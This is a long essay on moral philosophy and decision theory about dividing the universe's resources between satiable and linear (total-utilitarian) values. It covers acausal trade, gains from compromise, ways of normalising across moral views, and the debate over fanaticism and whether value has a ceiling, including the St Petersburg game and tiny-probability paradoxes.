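Another project is to trade with distant civilisations that may control far more resources than humanity does. Since no message could reach them, the trade would have to be "acausal", meaning that each side does what the other wants because it expects the other to reason in the same way. Humanity would trade with the most valuable partners first, so later trades would bring less, and learning how to trade this way might also have diminishing returns. But if the partners want something done with humanity's galaxies and give in return in proportion to how many it offers, 1 percent of the galaxies will get humanity only 1 percent as much as all of them would.

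The third project is trade with beings who may be simulating this universe, an idea close to the one in Dai's sequel. Humanity would start with the simulators most likely to exist, so later deals would be worth less.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think all three ideas deserve more study, but they doubt that any of them makes classical utilitarianism easy to satisfy. People would still have to devote the future to something very specific and unusual, such as acausal trade. A civilisation that filled every galaxy with happy people but never looked for infinite value could miss nearly everything that matters to a classical utilitarian. The returns to extra resources also might not diminish. If resources can produce infinite value, a classical utilitarian would still want as much of that value as possible, on some ways of representing infinite amounts.

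A value that is hard to satisfy by accident may still not need a large share of resources. If the returns to one of these projects fell steeply, a utilitarian who controlled 1 percent of the galaxies could carry it out herself and lose little by letting others use the rest as they liked.

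## Splitting resources between satiable and linear values, from 2020

If none of those projects succeeds, a total utilitarian still wants nearly every galaxy. In 2020, Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that the utilitarian could have nearly all of them while people with ordinary wants got most of what they hoped for.

### Three policies

Their example concerns digital minds, which run on computers. Some of these could be "super-beneficiaries", superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a being, which he called a utility monster, in a 1974 objection to utilitarianism. Digital minds might be that efficient simply because they need little energy to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month can run ten digital minds for a year, it supports 120 times as much life when it goes to them. They might also never tire of a pleasure,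 or they might feel pleasures as intense as the worst human agonies. Once such beings existed, a simple utilitarian would give them everything and let humanity die out when it was no longer useful.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. The first gives all resources to humans, the second gives all of them to super-beneficiaries, and the third gives 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. A total utilitarian should regard the third as about 99.99 percent as good as the second. By ordinary human standards, the third may be more than 90 percent as good as the first, because digital minds could make the economy many orders of magnitude richer than it is now.

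Suppose, for simplicity, that each side sees no value in the other's favourite policy, and that the two extremes are equally likely. Each side then expects half of what it wants. If each side trades ten percentage points of its chance of getting everything for a chance of the split, the split has a 20 percent chance. The human side's expected value rises from 50 to 58 percent, and the utilitarian side's rises to almost 60. If they settle on the split for certain, the human side gets 90 percent of what it wants and the utilitarian side gets 99.99 percent.

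The two sides can give up unequal amounts and both still gain. The human side gains as long as it gives up fewer than nine points for each point the utilitarian gives up, and the utilitarian gains as long as he gives up fewer than 9,999 points for each point the human side gives up. Shulman and Bostrom see several reasons to want such a shift towards the split, including the chance that one's own moral view is mistaken and the political benefits of getting along.

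Much depends on the 90 percent figure, and *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on the paper, objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain where it comes from. A very productive economy alone doesn't make a tiny share of the output nearly as good as all of it. The commentary suggests that they may have been relying on diminishing returns, and notes that Bostrom was less sure of those in 2003.

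The 90 percent figure requires a curve that flattens early. A 0.01 percent share is worth 1 percent on the square root curve and about 60 percent on the logarithmic curve with *K* = 10¹⁰. To reach 90 percent, the logarithmic curve would need a *K* of about 10⁴⁰, and the exponential curve a *k* of about 23,000. But if the resources are the whole affectable universe, 0.01 percent is 2 million galaxies, or 100 million stars for each of ten billion people, so 90 percent could easily be too low for anyone with modest wants.

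### The shape of the trade-off

A trade-off curve shows how much each side gets under every possible division. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* compares such a curve with a straight line showing what the two sides can expect if they fight and the winner takes everything. The table makes the same comparison for a linear side and a satiable side whose value follows the exponential curve with *k* at about 23,000. The last column gives what the linear side would expect from a winner-takes-all lottery that is exactly as good for the satiable side as the split.

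| Share for the satiable side | Satiable side gets | Linear side gets from the split | Linear side expects from the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 21% | 99.999% | 79% |
| 0.003% | 50% | 99.997% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 99.99% | 10% |
| 0.03% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 0.1% |
| 1% | nearly 100% | 99% | nearly 0% |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 50% | nearly 0% |

With the satiable side's score on the horizontal axis, the curve is almost flat along the top of the graph, then drops almost vertically at the right-hand edge. Near the top right corner, both sides score close to their maximum. The lottery line runs diagonally, far below the curve.

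The two sides can reach that corner even if one is much stronger. Suppose the satiable side has a 99.9 percent chance of winning a fight. The linear side can match the value that side expects from fighting by offering it 0.03 percent of the resources, which raises the linear side's own expected value from 0.1 to 99.97 percent. If the linear side has the 99.9 percent chance, it can give up as much as 0.1 percent of the resources for certainty, which is more than the satiable side needs. Tomasik compares this to insurance, where both parties gain from the contract because the risk matters a great deal to the customer and very little to the insurer.

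When both sides have linear values, the curve and the lottery line are the same. Tomasik imagines one side that wants as many paperclips as possible and another that wants as many staples as possible. If the first side is twice as powerful, it is indifferent between getting two thirds of everything for certain and having a two-thirds chance of getting everything. Neither side expects to do better from a split than from the lottery, although both may still prefer to split to avoid the losses from fighting.

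An agent whose values have increasing returns to resources prefers a lottery to a split. Tomasik's example is an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the maximum value, so it would rather take a 50 percent chance of getting all of it. He thinks such agents are rare. Even this agent should make a deal with a satiable neighbour, because 99.99 percent of all matter would still give it 99.98 percent of the maximum value.

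### Trades over place, date and risk

In 2025, Forethought described a split in which the linear side gives up even less. Suppose most people think a common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value, and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and leave every other galaxy to the utilitarians, who would lose only one galaxy in 20 billion. Forethought thinks the utilitarians might get this split through trade even if they were a tiny minority, since the majority would be giving up galaxies it had little use for.

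The two groups fit together partly because they want resources in different places. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay about such divisions, distinguishes two clusters of values at opposite extremes. Values in the first cluster give extra weight to the near future and depend on which atoms things are made of, while those in the second grow with resources without limit and count all times equally. The essay also divides resources into near and distant ones, so each cluster can have the resources that suit it.

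Two sides with linear values can also gain from such differences. In Tomasik's example, paperclip makers who need planets with iron could trade their stars for the planets of a group that needs energy. Forethought expects several kinds of trade to survive in a technologically mature society, because people will still care about different places and times and feel differently about risk. Trades based on conflicting predictions may become rarer once everyone has superintelligent advice.

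Suppose a woman and a man, both with linear values, have equal claims to 20 billion galaxies. She values each galaxy in the nearer half nine times as much as each one in the farther half, while he values them all equally. If each takes half of both regions, each gets 50 percent of what all the galaxies would be worth to them. If she takes the whole nearer half and he takes the farther half, she gets 90 percent and he still gets 50. She could share the gain by giving him a billion of her galaxies, which would leave her with 81 percent and him with 55.

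The gains can be even larger when people differ in how much they value the future. Suppose some stars yield a steady flow of value for a billion years. One person discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and another counts every year equally. If the first person uses all the stars for the first 1,000 years and then hands them over, she gets 99.996 percent of what she wants and the second person gets 99.9999 percent of what he wants. But he has to trust her, or her successors, to hand them over on time.

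A trade over risk might involve galaxies that aliens may already have settled. Suppose a satiable person needs one empty galaxy and holds claims to three distant ones, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being empty. She has an 87.5 percent chance of getting what she needs. A linear neighbour offers her a nearby galaxy that is certainly empty in exchange for all three claims. If she accepts, she is sure to get what she needs, and he gets an average of 1.5 empty galaxies for the one he gave up.

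Two sides with linear values can't make these trades if they want the same galaxies at the same time. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* notes that most kinds of moral trade work less well when everyone's values are linear, though such people can still gain by funding goods they all value.

### When small wants add up

Satiable people leave most of the universe for others only if their combined claims are small. If ten billion people each want one galaxy, they will take half of the 20 billion. A total utilitarian then loses half of the achievable value, although each person asked for only one 20-billionth of the universe. If each wants one star instead, together they will take only a fiftieth of an average galaxy.

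Someone who owns a galaxy but needs only one of its 500 billion stars can sell the rest, so a buyer with linear values could still end up with nearly everything. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* criticises a scenario that allows such sales. The essay compares it with Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. It proposes a ban on selling space resources. If everyone had a galaxy, such a ban would prevent utilitarians from acquiring half the affectable universe, even if hardly anyone used more than a star.

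The essay also challenges the idea that most people are satiable. Extra mansions soon add little, but extra years of life may keep adding value. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much negentropy as one, so their owner might live a thousand times as long. If people value each extra year equally, and can use that much negentropy to live longer, they are as resource-hungry as a total utilitarian. Bostrom points out that the moments of a life must happen in order, which sets some limit, but the limit could be high enough that ten billion long lives would require vast resources.

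A satiable group can also grow. If ten billion people have a right to a galaxy each, one doubling of their number uses up the affectable universe. If each has a right to a star, it takes about forty doublings. Forty doublings take about 2,800 years at 1 percent growth, but only forty years if digital people each make one copy of themselves a year. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such growth would make claims for public support "effectively insatiable".

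Shulman and Bostrom ask what societies would do if people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely step in, perhaps by issuing a limited number of permits or by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child's needs. Shulman and Bostrom think similar rules could be fair for digital minds that can reproduce as easily. Another solution is to give a group of digital minds a fixed share of resources and let its members decide how many of them should live on it. The group would then take no more from its neighbours as it grew, though each member's part would shrink.

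### Refused and broken deals

People sometimes reject deals that would require them to give up almost nothing. Tomasik mentions research on "sacred values", which suggests that offering people money to give up something sacred makes them less willing to compromise. They are more open to exchanging one sacred thing for another. Two sides may also want the same small place, such as Earth or a holy site on it, and no number of distant galaxies will make up for losing it.

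Others refuse because they expect better terms later. Tomasik compares them to the founders of a young company deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was below that. A majority may also see no need to bargain. Forethought warns that such a majority could vote to ban things that a minority values highly, even if the majority gains little from the ban.

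Shulman and Bostrom think it is harder to make a deal last than to find one that suits both sides. A total utilitarian has reason to promise humans 0.01 percent of resources while he might still lose everything. Once he controls the rest, that reason is gone, and by his own values he would gain another 0.01 percent by taking their share. The gain is small, but he would also lose little by taking it if nobody can resist him. The satiable side has much less to gain from breaking the deal, so it is the side that needs protection.

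The human side's willingness to sign should depend on how likely the deal is to last. Suppose it has an even chance of winning everything without a deal, and the split is worth 90 percent as much to it as winning everything if the utilitarians keep their word, and nothing if they don't. It should accept only if the chance that they keep their word is above about 56 percent. If the human side's chance of winning were 10 percent, that threshold would fall to about 11 percent.

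Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and who pass on that wish to the successors they design. They note that societies already protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They take seriously the worry that it is wrong to engineer someone's consent, but reply that whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some preferences, so it may be reasonable to choose ones with good effects.

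Distance makes enforcement harder. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquers a galaxy, its neighbours may not find out for millions of years. It discusses one remedy, putting a superintelligent AI on every probe to enforce property rights wherever the probe lands. The AI would have to be in place before launch, since nobody could catch up with the probes later. *On Owning Galaxies* expresses doubt that such rights will reflect today's wealth, even if the AI systems in charge care about humanity's interests.

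### One person with several views

A single person can face the same conflict if she is unsure which view of value is right. Shulman and Bostrom consider someone who thinks it would probably be best to give all resources to super-beneficiaries but has some doubts. Under some ways of handling that doubt, she would still give them everything, but Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that she should set something aside for existing humans.

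Her answer depends on how she compares the views. In an example from "No Easy Eutopia", MacAskill and Moorhouse split a person's confidence evenly among three views. The example uses these numbers.

| Outcome | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

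The simplest method is to average each row. Common-sense utopia then scores (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.533, so a guarantee of it is as good as a 53.3 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 46.7 percent chance of extinction. But the shared scale is only a convention, since multiplying every number in a column by the same positive constant still describes that view accurately.

Range normalisation chooses these constants so that the gap between the worst and the best outcome is the same on every view. Before scaling, that gap is 2 on the first two views and 10,001 on the third, so the third view has almost no influence over choices among good futures. Variance normalisation instead divides each view's values by their standard deviation under a fixed probability distribution over outcomes. Matching the views in pairs gives the worst future the same value on the unlimited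 view as on the ceiling-only view, which multiplies the first column by 10,000.

The next table applies all four methods to their numbers. For variance normalisation, it assumes that the four outcomes are equally likely.

| What the views have in common | Relative weight of the three columns | Common-sense utopia, as a share of the best future |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and best | 1 : 1 : 1 | 53.3% |
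| Gap between worst and best (range) | 1 : 1 : 0.0002 | 40% |
| Variance | 1 : 0.9 : 0.0002 | 38% |
| Agreement between pairs | 10,000 : 1 : 1 | 0.026% |

With the first method, she would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia only for a better than even chance of the best future. With the last method, a one in 3,800 chance would be enough, even though her confidence in each view is the same.

The first two methods have the flaw described earlier, that the unlimited view loses influence when the known universe grows. Variance normalisation avoids this only if the probability distribution already allowed for a larger universe and stays the same after the discovery.

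The result also depends on the choice of distribution. If common-sense utopia has an 89 percent chance, extinction 9 percent, and the best and worst futures 1 percent each, common-sense utopia is worth 26 percent of the best future instead of 38. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation, like the simpler rule of following whichever theory one finds most plausible, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person takes seriously.

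The simpler rule shows how this can happen. Suppose someone favours one theory on Monday and makes a choice that gains 1 unit by that theory but loses 10 by another. On Tuesday she slightly prefers the other theory and makes a choice that gains 1 unit by it but loses 10 by the first. She is then 9 units worse off by both theories.

### How much to set aside

Someone unsure between a satiable and a linear view can calculate whether to set aside a share *s* that fully meets the satiable one. Let *q* be her confidence in the satiable view, and let *R* be how many times more is at stake on the linear view between having nothing and having everything. Assume that the linear view gives no credit for what happens in the share. Setting it aside is then worthwhile if

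*q* / (1 − *q*) > *Rs*.

The table gives the lowest confidence in the satiable view that would justify setting aside each share.

| *R* | 0.01% of everything | The Milky Way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | one in 20 billion |
| 10,000 | 50% | one in 2 million |
| 20 billion | 99.99995% | 50% |

If the stakes are equal on the two views, almost any doubt about the linear view justifies setting aside 0.01 percent of the universe. If 10,000 times more is at stake on the linear view, as when MacAskill and Moorhouse compare views in pairs, she needs to think the satiable view at least as likely as the linear one to justify setting aside that much. But a one in 2 million chance that the satiable view is right would be enough to justify setting aside just the Milky Way. In the last row, each galaxy matters as much on the linear view as the whole ideal does on the satiable view. Even then, a single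 star is worth setting aside if the satiable view has more than a one in 500 billion chance of being right.

She could avoid choosing a scale by having delegates for the views bargain with each other, as in the moral parliament. If she is 1 percent confident in the satiable view, its delegate has a 1 percent say over everything and would trade nearly all of that for a guaranteed star. Dividing the resources in proportion to her confidence would be wasteful by comparison, since someone two-thirds confident in the satiable view would set aside more than 13 billion galaxies for an ideal that needs one star.

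The case for devoting a star to common-sense utopia is weakest if she thinks the best use of one star matters as much on the linear view as common-sense utopia does on the satiable one. She then needs to be more than 50 percent confident in the satiable view to justify it. The threshold is lower if the linear view also assigns some value to common-sense utopia, as total utilitarianism does because the people there are happy. If their lives produce half as much wellbeing as the best use of the star would, the threshold falls to one third.

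## Gambles and the case for a ceiling on value

Suppose a total utilitarian can choose between half of the affectable universe for certain and a 51 percent chance of all of it, with nothing otherwise. If value rises linearly with resources, the half is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.51, so the gamble is better by his standards. Someone who values resources by their square root would need a chance above about 71 percent to give up the same half.

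A long series of such gambles looks much worse than one. Suppose he starts with a single star and can keep staking everything he has on a 51 percent chance of doubling it. Each round raises his expected holdings by 2 percent, so he never has a reason to stop. He needs about 73 wins in a row to own all 10²² stars. The chance of that is about one in 2 × 10²¹, so he will almost certainly end up with nothing.

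Examples like this are one reason to think that value has a ceiling, though only a low ceiling makes sharing cheap.

### Utopia or a tiny chance of everything

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If the near-best future counts as 1, the gamble is worth 10⁻⁵ on every curve. The table compares the gamble's value with that of one star put to its best use, which stands in for the utopia.

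| Curve | Value of a 1% share | Value of one star | Gamble's value ÷ star's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 10⁻²² | 10¹⁷ |
| Exponential, *k* = 1 | 1.6% | 1.6 × 10⁻²² | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Exponential, *k* = 1,000 | about 99.995% | 10⁻¹⁹ | 10¹⁴ |
| Exponential, *k* = 7 × 10²¹ | 100% | 0.5 | 0.00002 |

All three exponential curves have a ceiling, but a person would prefer the utopia only under the last one. With *k* = 1, the ceiling is so high that she ranks these options almost exactly as a total utilitarian does. With *k* = 1,000, she would happily accept 1 percent of the universe, but she still prefers the gamble to a single star.

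If value has a ceiling, a certain good is better than any gamble with a low enough chance of success, however large the prize. Forethought's essay on the Saturation View gives the threshold. If getting nothing has value 0, a certain outcome *B* beats every gamble that has a chance *p* of success and otherwise yields nothing, provided that *p* is less than *V*(*B*)/*V*max, where *V*max is the ceiling. When *B* is one star on the *k* = 1 curve, this guarantee covers only chances below about 10⁻²².

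If value has no ceiling, a large enough prize can make a gamble worth taking however long the odds. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any finite value *v* and any probability above zero, some finite value *V* is large enough that getting *V* with that probability is better than getting *v* for certain.

### The St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 unit to the expected value (half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8), so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite.

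This conflicts with the axioms that gave value its numerical meaning. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers gambles with finitely many outcomes, where unlimited value causes no trouble. But if the axioms also apply to this game, continuity requires some gamble between the game and nothing to be exactly as good as one star, since the game is better than the star and the star is better than nothing. No such gamble exists, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance to play has infinite expected value, and a zero chance has none. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace this point back at least to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1965.

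A ceiling on value removes the problem, even if the ceiling is extremely high. If value stopped growing at 1,024 units, the game would be worth 11 units. If it stopped at 10¹⁰⁰ units, the game would be worth about 333.

### A lottery better than itself

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without assigning numbers to outcomes or assuming that the ranking is complete or transitive. He starts with a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless series of better ones, X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on. Each is more than twice as good as the one before, meaning that a 50% chance of it, with X₀ otherwise, is better than getting the one before for certain. He then takes a lottery with the chances in the second column and replaces each outcome with something better.

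| Outcome | Chance | Better replacement |
|---|---|---|
| X₀ | 1/2 | Even chance of X₀ or X₁ |
| X₁ | 1/4 | Even chance of X₀ or X₂ |
| X₂ | 1/8 | Even chance of X₀ or X₄ |
| X₄ | 1/16 | Even chance of X₀ or X₈ |
| … | … | … |

Christiano's dominance principle holds that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, so the new lottery should be better than the original. But the new lottery gives a 1/4 chance of X₁ (half of 1/2), a 1/8 chance of X₂, a 1/16 chance of X₄, and so on, with the remaining 1/2 chance assigned to X₀. These are the same probabilities as in the original lottery, so the principle implies that the lottery is better than itself.

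One response is to treat all infinitely good prospects as equal or incomparable. But then a person who already faces such a prospect no longer cares about getting an extra dollar in every possible world, or about doubling the chance of every good one. Another response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but then several improvements can together make a prospect worse when one of the chances falls below it.

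The contradiction gets worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as good. Suppose the prizes are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The first four terms of the expected value are 0.5, −0.75, 1.125 and about −1.69. If we pair the terms from the start, every pair is negative, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. But if we set the first term aside and pair the rest, the first term and every pair are positive, so the same lottery seems better than nothing.

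Several readers replied that unlimited value is harmless if very large payoffs are unlikely enough to keep expected value finite. Christiano answered that his own beliefs about how many happy people might exist already resemble the St Petersburg game, in which expected value is infinite. He thought the most appealing option for someone committed to unlimited value might be to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty.

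### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas's paradox poses a problem even for people who distrust infinite lotteries, because every prize in it is finite. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, since the prize is ten times larger and the risk is tiny. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

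Every trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. We have to give up at least one of these judgements. Beckstead and Thomas show that the same choice arises for any good that can come in unlimited amounts.

- **Recklessness** accepts the last ticket. For any certain payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, some finite payoff at that probability is better.
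- **Timidity** rejects one of the trades. However strictly we define a "slight" fall in probability, there is some payoff for which no increase in size can make up for a slight fall.
- **Non-transitivity** accepts every trade but denies that the last ticket is therefore better than the first.

If people rank gambles by expected value, recklessness amounts to having no ceiling on value, and timidity to having one. Beckstead and Thomas don't examine non-transitivity in depth, but the basic problem is that a person who prefers each new ticket to the one before, and the first to the last, could pay a small fee for every swap and end up with her first ticket, minus the fees.

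Timidity has stranger consequences than refusing one trade. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Now suppose it is changed to save ten times as many lives in 99 percent of the winning cases and one fewer in the rest. That seems a clear improvement. After 1,000 such changes, each applied to the same cases, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves none. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original raffle, which means that at least one of the changes was not an improvement according to the theory.

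Timid theories also make distant events matter in odd ways. Suppose you can create either some number of lives with a tiny probability, or a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. The second option seems obviously better. Now suppose people already exist in a galaxy you cannot affect, in exactly the circumstances where the second option would succeed. The first option then slightly raises the chance that anyone exists, while the second adds to a population that would exist anyway. In some such cases, a timid theory denies that the second option is better.

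Or suppose the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is almost at the ceiling. Then a coin toss that gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails could be better than one that gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails.

A person could instead keep value unlimited and discount unlikely extremes, but that is also a form of timidity. It implies that a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the probability cut-off is no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above the cut-off, of creating one life.

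Recklessness breaks a different principle, which is that one gamble is better than another if it is better than every prize the other could pay. A reckless person can construct a version of the St Petersburg game that she prefers to each of its possible prizes. If she and a friend each hold a ticket for a separate play of this game, then whatever the friend wins, she would rather keep her own unplayed ticket. Yet she can't say that her ticket was better than the friend's to begin with, because both offered the same prizes at the same odds.

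She will also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build a finite utopia, but they spend almost everything on research into infinite value for as long as any doubt remains.

### In defence of extreme gambles

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds the alternatives worse. In his main example, Dyson's Wager, the choice is between spending $2,000 on bednets and spending it on speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The bednets would certainly prevent one death from malaria, while the research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected value theory favours the research, and would still do so if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

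Most people recoil from that, but Wilkinson argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in a hundred as when it was one in a million. In other studies, many people treated a 1 percent risk of permanent harm from an operation as no risk, and many would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

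The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live only once, so a person who takes long shots will probably never see one succeed. Wilkinson thinks this is partly right for choices about one's own life. But how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions, and if they all maximise expected value, some of the long shots should succeed. That reply is weaker for a division of the cosmos, which nobody can repeat.

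Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must either be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability or rank gambles inconsistently when the stakes change scale. The person half satisfied by one star ranks them inconsistently, because she prefers a 51 percent chance of 0.002 stars to a certain 0.001, but a certain ten stars to a 51 percent chance of twenty. Defenders of a ceiling can accept this, since they believe the tenth star matters less than the first.

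His appeal to distant events is harder to dismiss. It updates Parfit's objection that Egyptology should not affect whether to have a child. However, Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that a fanatic can't fully satisfy separability either. Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates *w* happy lives, where *w* is 2, 4, 8 and so on. X and Y each have the same chances of creating one life fewer, so W is better than either. By separability, W here and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But an extra coin can link the lotteries like this:

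| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| X creates | 1 | 2*w* − 1 |
| Y creates | 2*w* − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2*w* | 2*w* |
| W here and W there | 2*w* | 2*w* |

X and Y each still have a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three and a 1/8 chance of seven, as required. But the two pairs always create the same number of lives, so neither pair can be better than the other. Russell concludes that the general principle behind this argument for fanaticism is inconsistent with fanaticism, although restricted versions of the principle still support it. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

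Rejecting fanaticism completely is no easier. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that nobody can respect anti-fanatical intuitions in every case while also holding that "better than" never runs in a circle, that a minimal dominance principle is true, and that any outcome could be better or worse.

Moral uncertainty can also lead to fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who applies expected utility theory to her doubts about which theory of value is right, and who follows the theories whenever they all agree. The overall value she assigns to an outcome is then a weighted sum of the values the theories assign to it. If even one theory has no ceiling on value, the sum has none either, however little confidence she has in that theory. Beckstead and Thomas note that she could avoid this by following only her favourite theory, though that rule has the flaws Gustafsson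 described.

### How high the ceiling can be

These arguments count against value without a ceiling, but they give almost no guidance on where the ceiling should be. The devil's trades become alarming only after the prizes exceed what is physically possible. Starting from one star, 22 tenfold increases bring the prize to all 10²² stars in the affectable universe, and the chance of success is still 97.8 percent at that point.

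Two people can both turn down later trades because their value has a ceiling, but have very different ceilings. One is half satisfied by a single star, on the exponential curve with *k* = 7 × 10²¹. She makes one trade, for a 99.9 percent chance of ten stars, and refuses the next. The other has an exponential curve that reaches 63 percent of its ceiling only at 10¹⁰⁰ stars. He keeps trading until he has a 90 percent chance of 10¹⁰¹ stars, then stops. Both are timid, and both avoid the St Petersburg paradox and Christiano's contradiction. But a 1 percent share of the affectable universe gives her practically everything she wants, while it gives him only 1 percent of the value he could get from all of it.

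The formal arguments may even favour his ceiling over hers. A low ceiling leads to the strange verdicts about risk and distant events at scales people could reach, while a ceiling near 10¹⁰⁰ stars leads to them mostly for amounts of value that no one will ever face.

MacAskill and Moorhouse regard a very high ceiling on value as under-motivated, because it does not fit the intuition that common-sense utopia is already close to the best. But a ceiling of any finite height avoids the paradoxes, which is a reason to adopt one. The case for a low ceiling has to rest on the intuition about utopia. Wilkinson's evidence about tiny probabilities does not directly undermine that intuition, since people prefer a sure utopia even to a 10 percent chance of a best-case future. Even a low ceiling may not produce satiable values if it applies to the whole universe and a great deal of value exists elsewhere.

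### Ranking a gamble and taking it

Within fanaticism, Russell separates the idea that some outcomes are enormously good from the idea that a tiny chance of such an outcome can be worth a large sacrifice. A person could accept the first and reject the second by limiting the total only when she compares gambles. Her value is then concave on a scale defined by gambles, so she will accept a small certain share. But if she measures her loss by how much good there would be, a 1 percent share still leaves out 99 percent of that good.

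She could also rank gambles as a total utilitarian does but refuse to take some of them. But MacAskill and Moorhouse find it counterintuitive even to value a tiny chance of a vast future so highly. Beckstead and Thomas don't claim that people should always choose the best prospect, though they are inclined to think that people often should.

A rule against extreme gambles can prevent war even if the people who follow it still want more resources. Suppose a total utilitarian controls 1 percent of the galaxies and has a 5 percent chance of seizing the rest in a war that would otherwise destroy everything he has. By his ranking, the war is five times as good as the status quo, but he refuses to stake other people's lives on it. If a neighbour then offers him another 1 percent of the galaxies in exchange for something he can safely give up, his rule doesn't apply because the trade isn't a gamble.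 The extra galaxies would double what he can achieve, so he will give up far more for them than someone who needs only one star and already has it.

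## What people want as they grow richer

How many people would be content with a single star is partly an empirical question. No one has ever owned a star or a galaxy, so the evidence comes from how people use money, how they feel when they have more of it, and what they say they would pay to protect birds and wilderness.

### How fast money loses its worth

An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists measure this decline with the elasticity of marginal utility, ε. When income rises by 1 percent, the worth of an extra dollar falls by about ε percent. Total value is logarithmic in income if ε is exactly 1 and has a ceiling if ε is greater than 1.

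Suppose a person's income could grow ten-billion-fold. The last column shows how much of the possible gain over her present income she would get from 1 percent of that larger income.

| ε | Worth of an extra dollar after income doubles | Ceiling? | Value of a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 66% of what it was | No | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | No | 80% |
| 1.25 | 42% | Yes | 99% |
| 1.5 | 35% | Yes | 99.99% |

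Economists have inferred ε from how households spread their spending over time, how they buy food and insurance, how steeply governments tax high incomes, and how happy people say they are. For Britain and the United States, the average estimates mostly lie between 1.2 and 1.7. If those figures held at every scale, people would lose almost nothing by sharing the cosmos.

Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that every such method depends on strong assumptions. Happiness surveys measure ε only if each step on the scale represents the same amount of wellbeing, both along one person's scale and across people. Tax rates may reflect a special concern for the poor as well as the declining value of extra money. A household that spreads its spending evenly over the years may simply prefer stability. Even a person's choices between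 lotteries show only which she prefers, and many different measures of her wellbeing would fit those choices.

The point about lotteries matters less for working out how much is lost by sharing, because the value of a share is defined by the gambles a person would accept for it. But most estimates of ε come from how people save, not from how they gamble.

Another kind of evidence suggests a much lower ε. In *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, Drupp, Turk and colleagues pooled 396 studies of ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature. The studies gave 735 pairs of incomes and amounts people said they would pay. Willingness to pay rose with income at an elasticity of about 0.6, so people with ten times the income would pay roughly four times as much.

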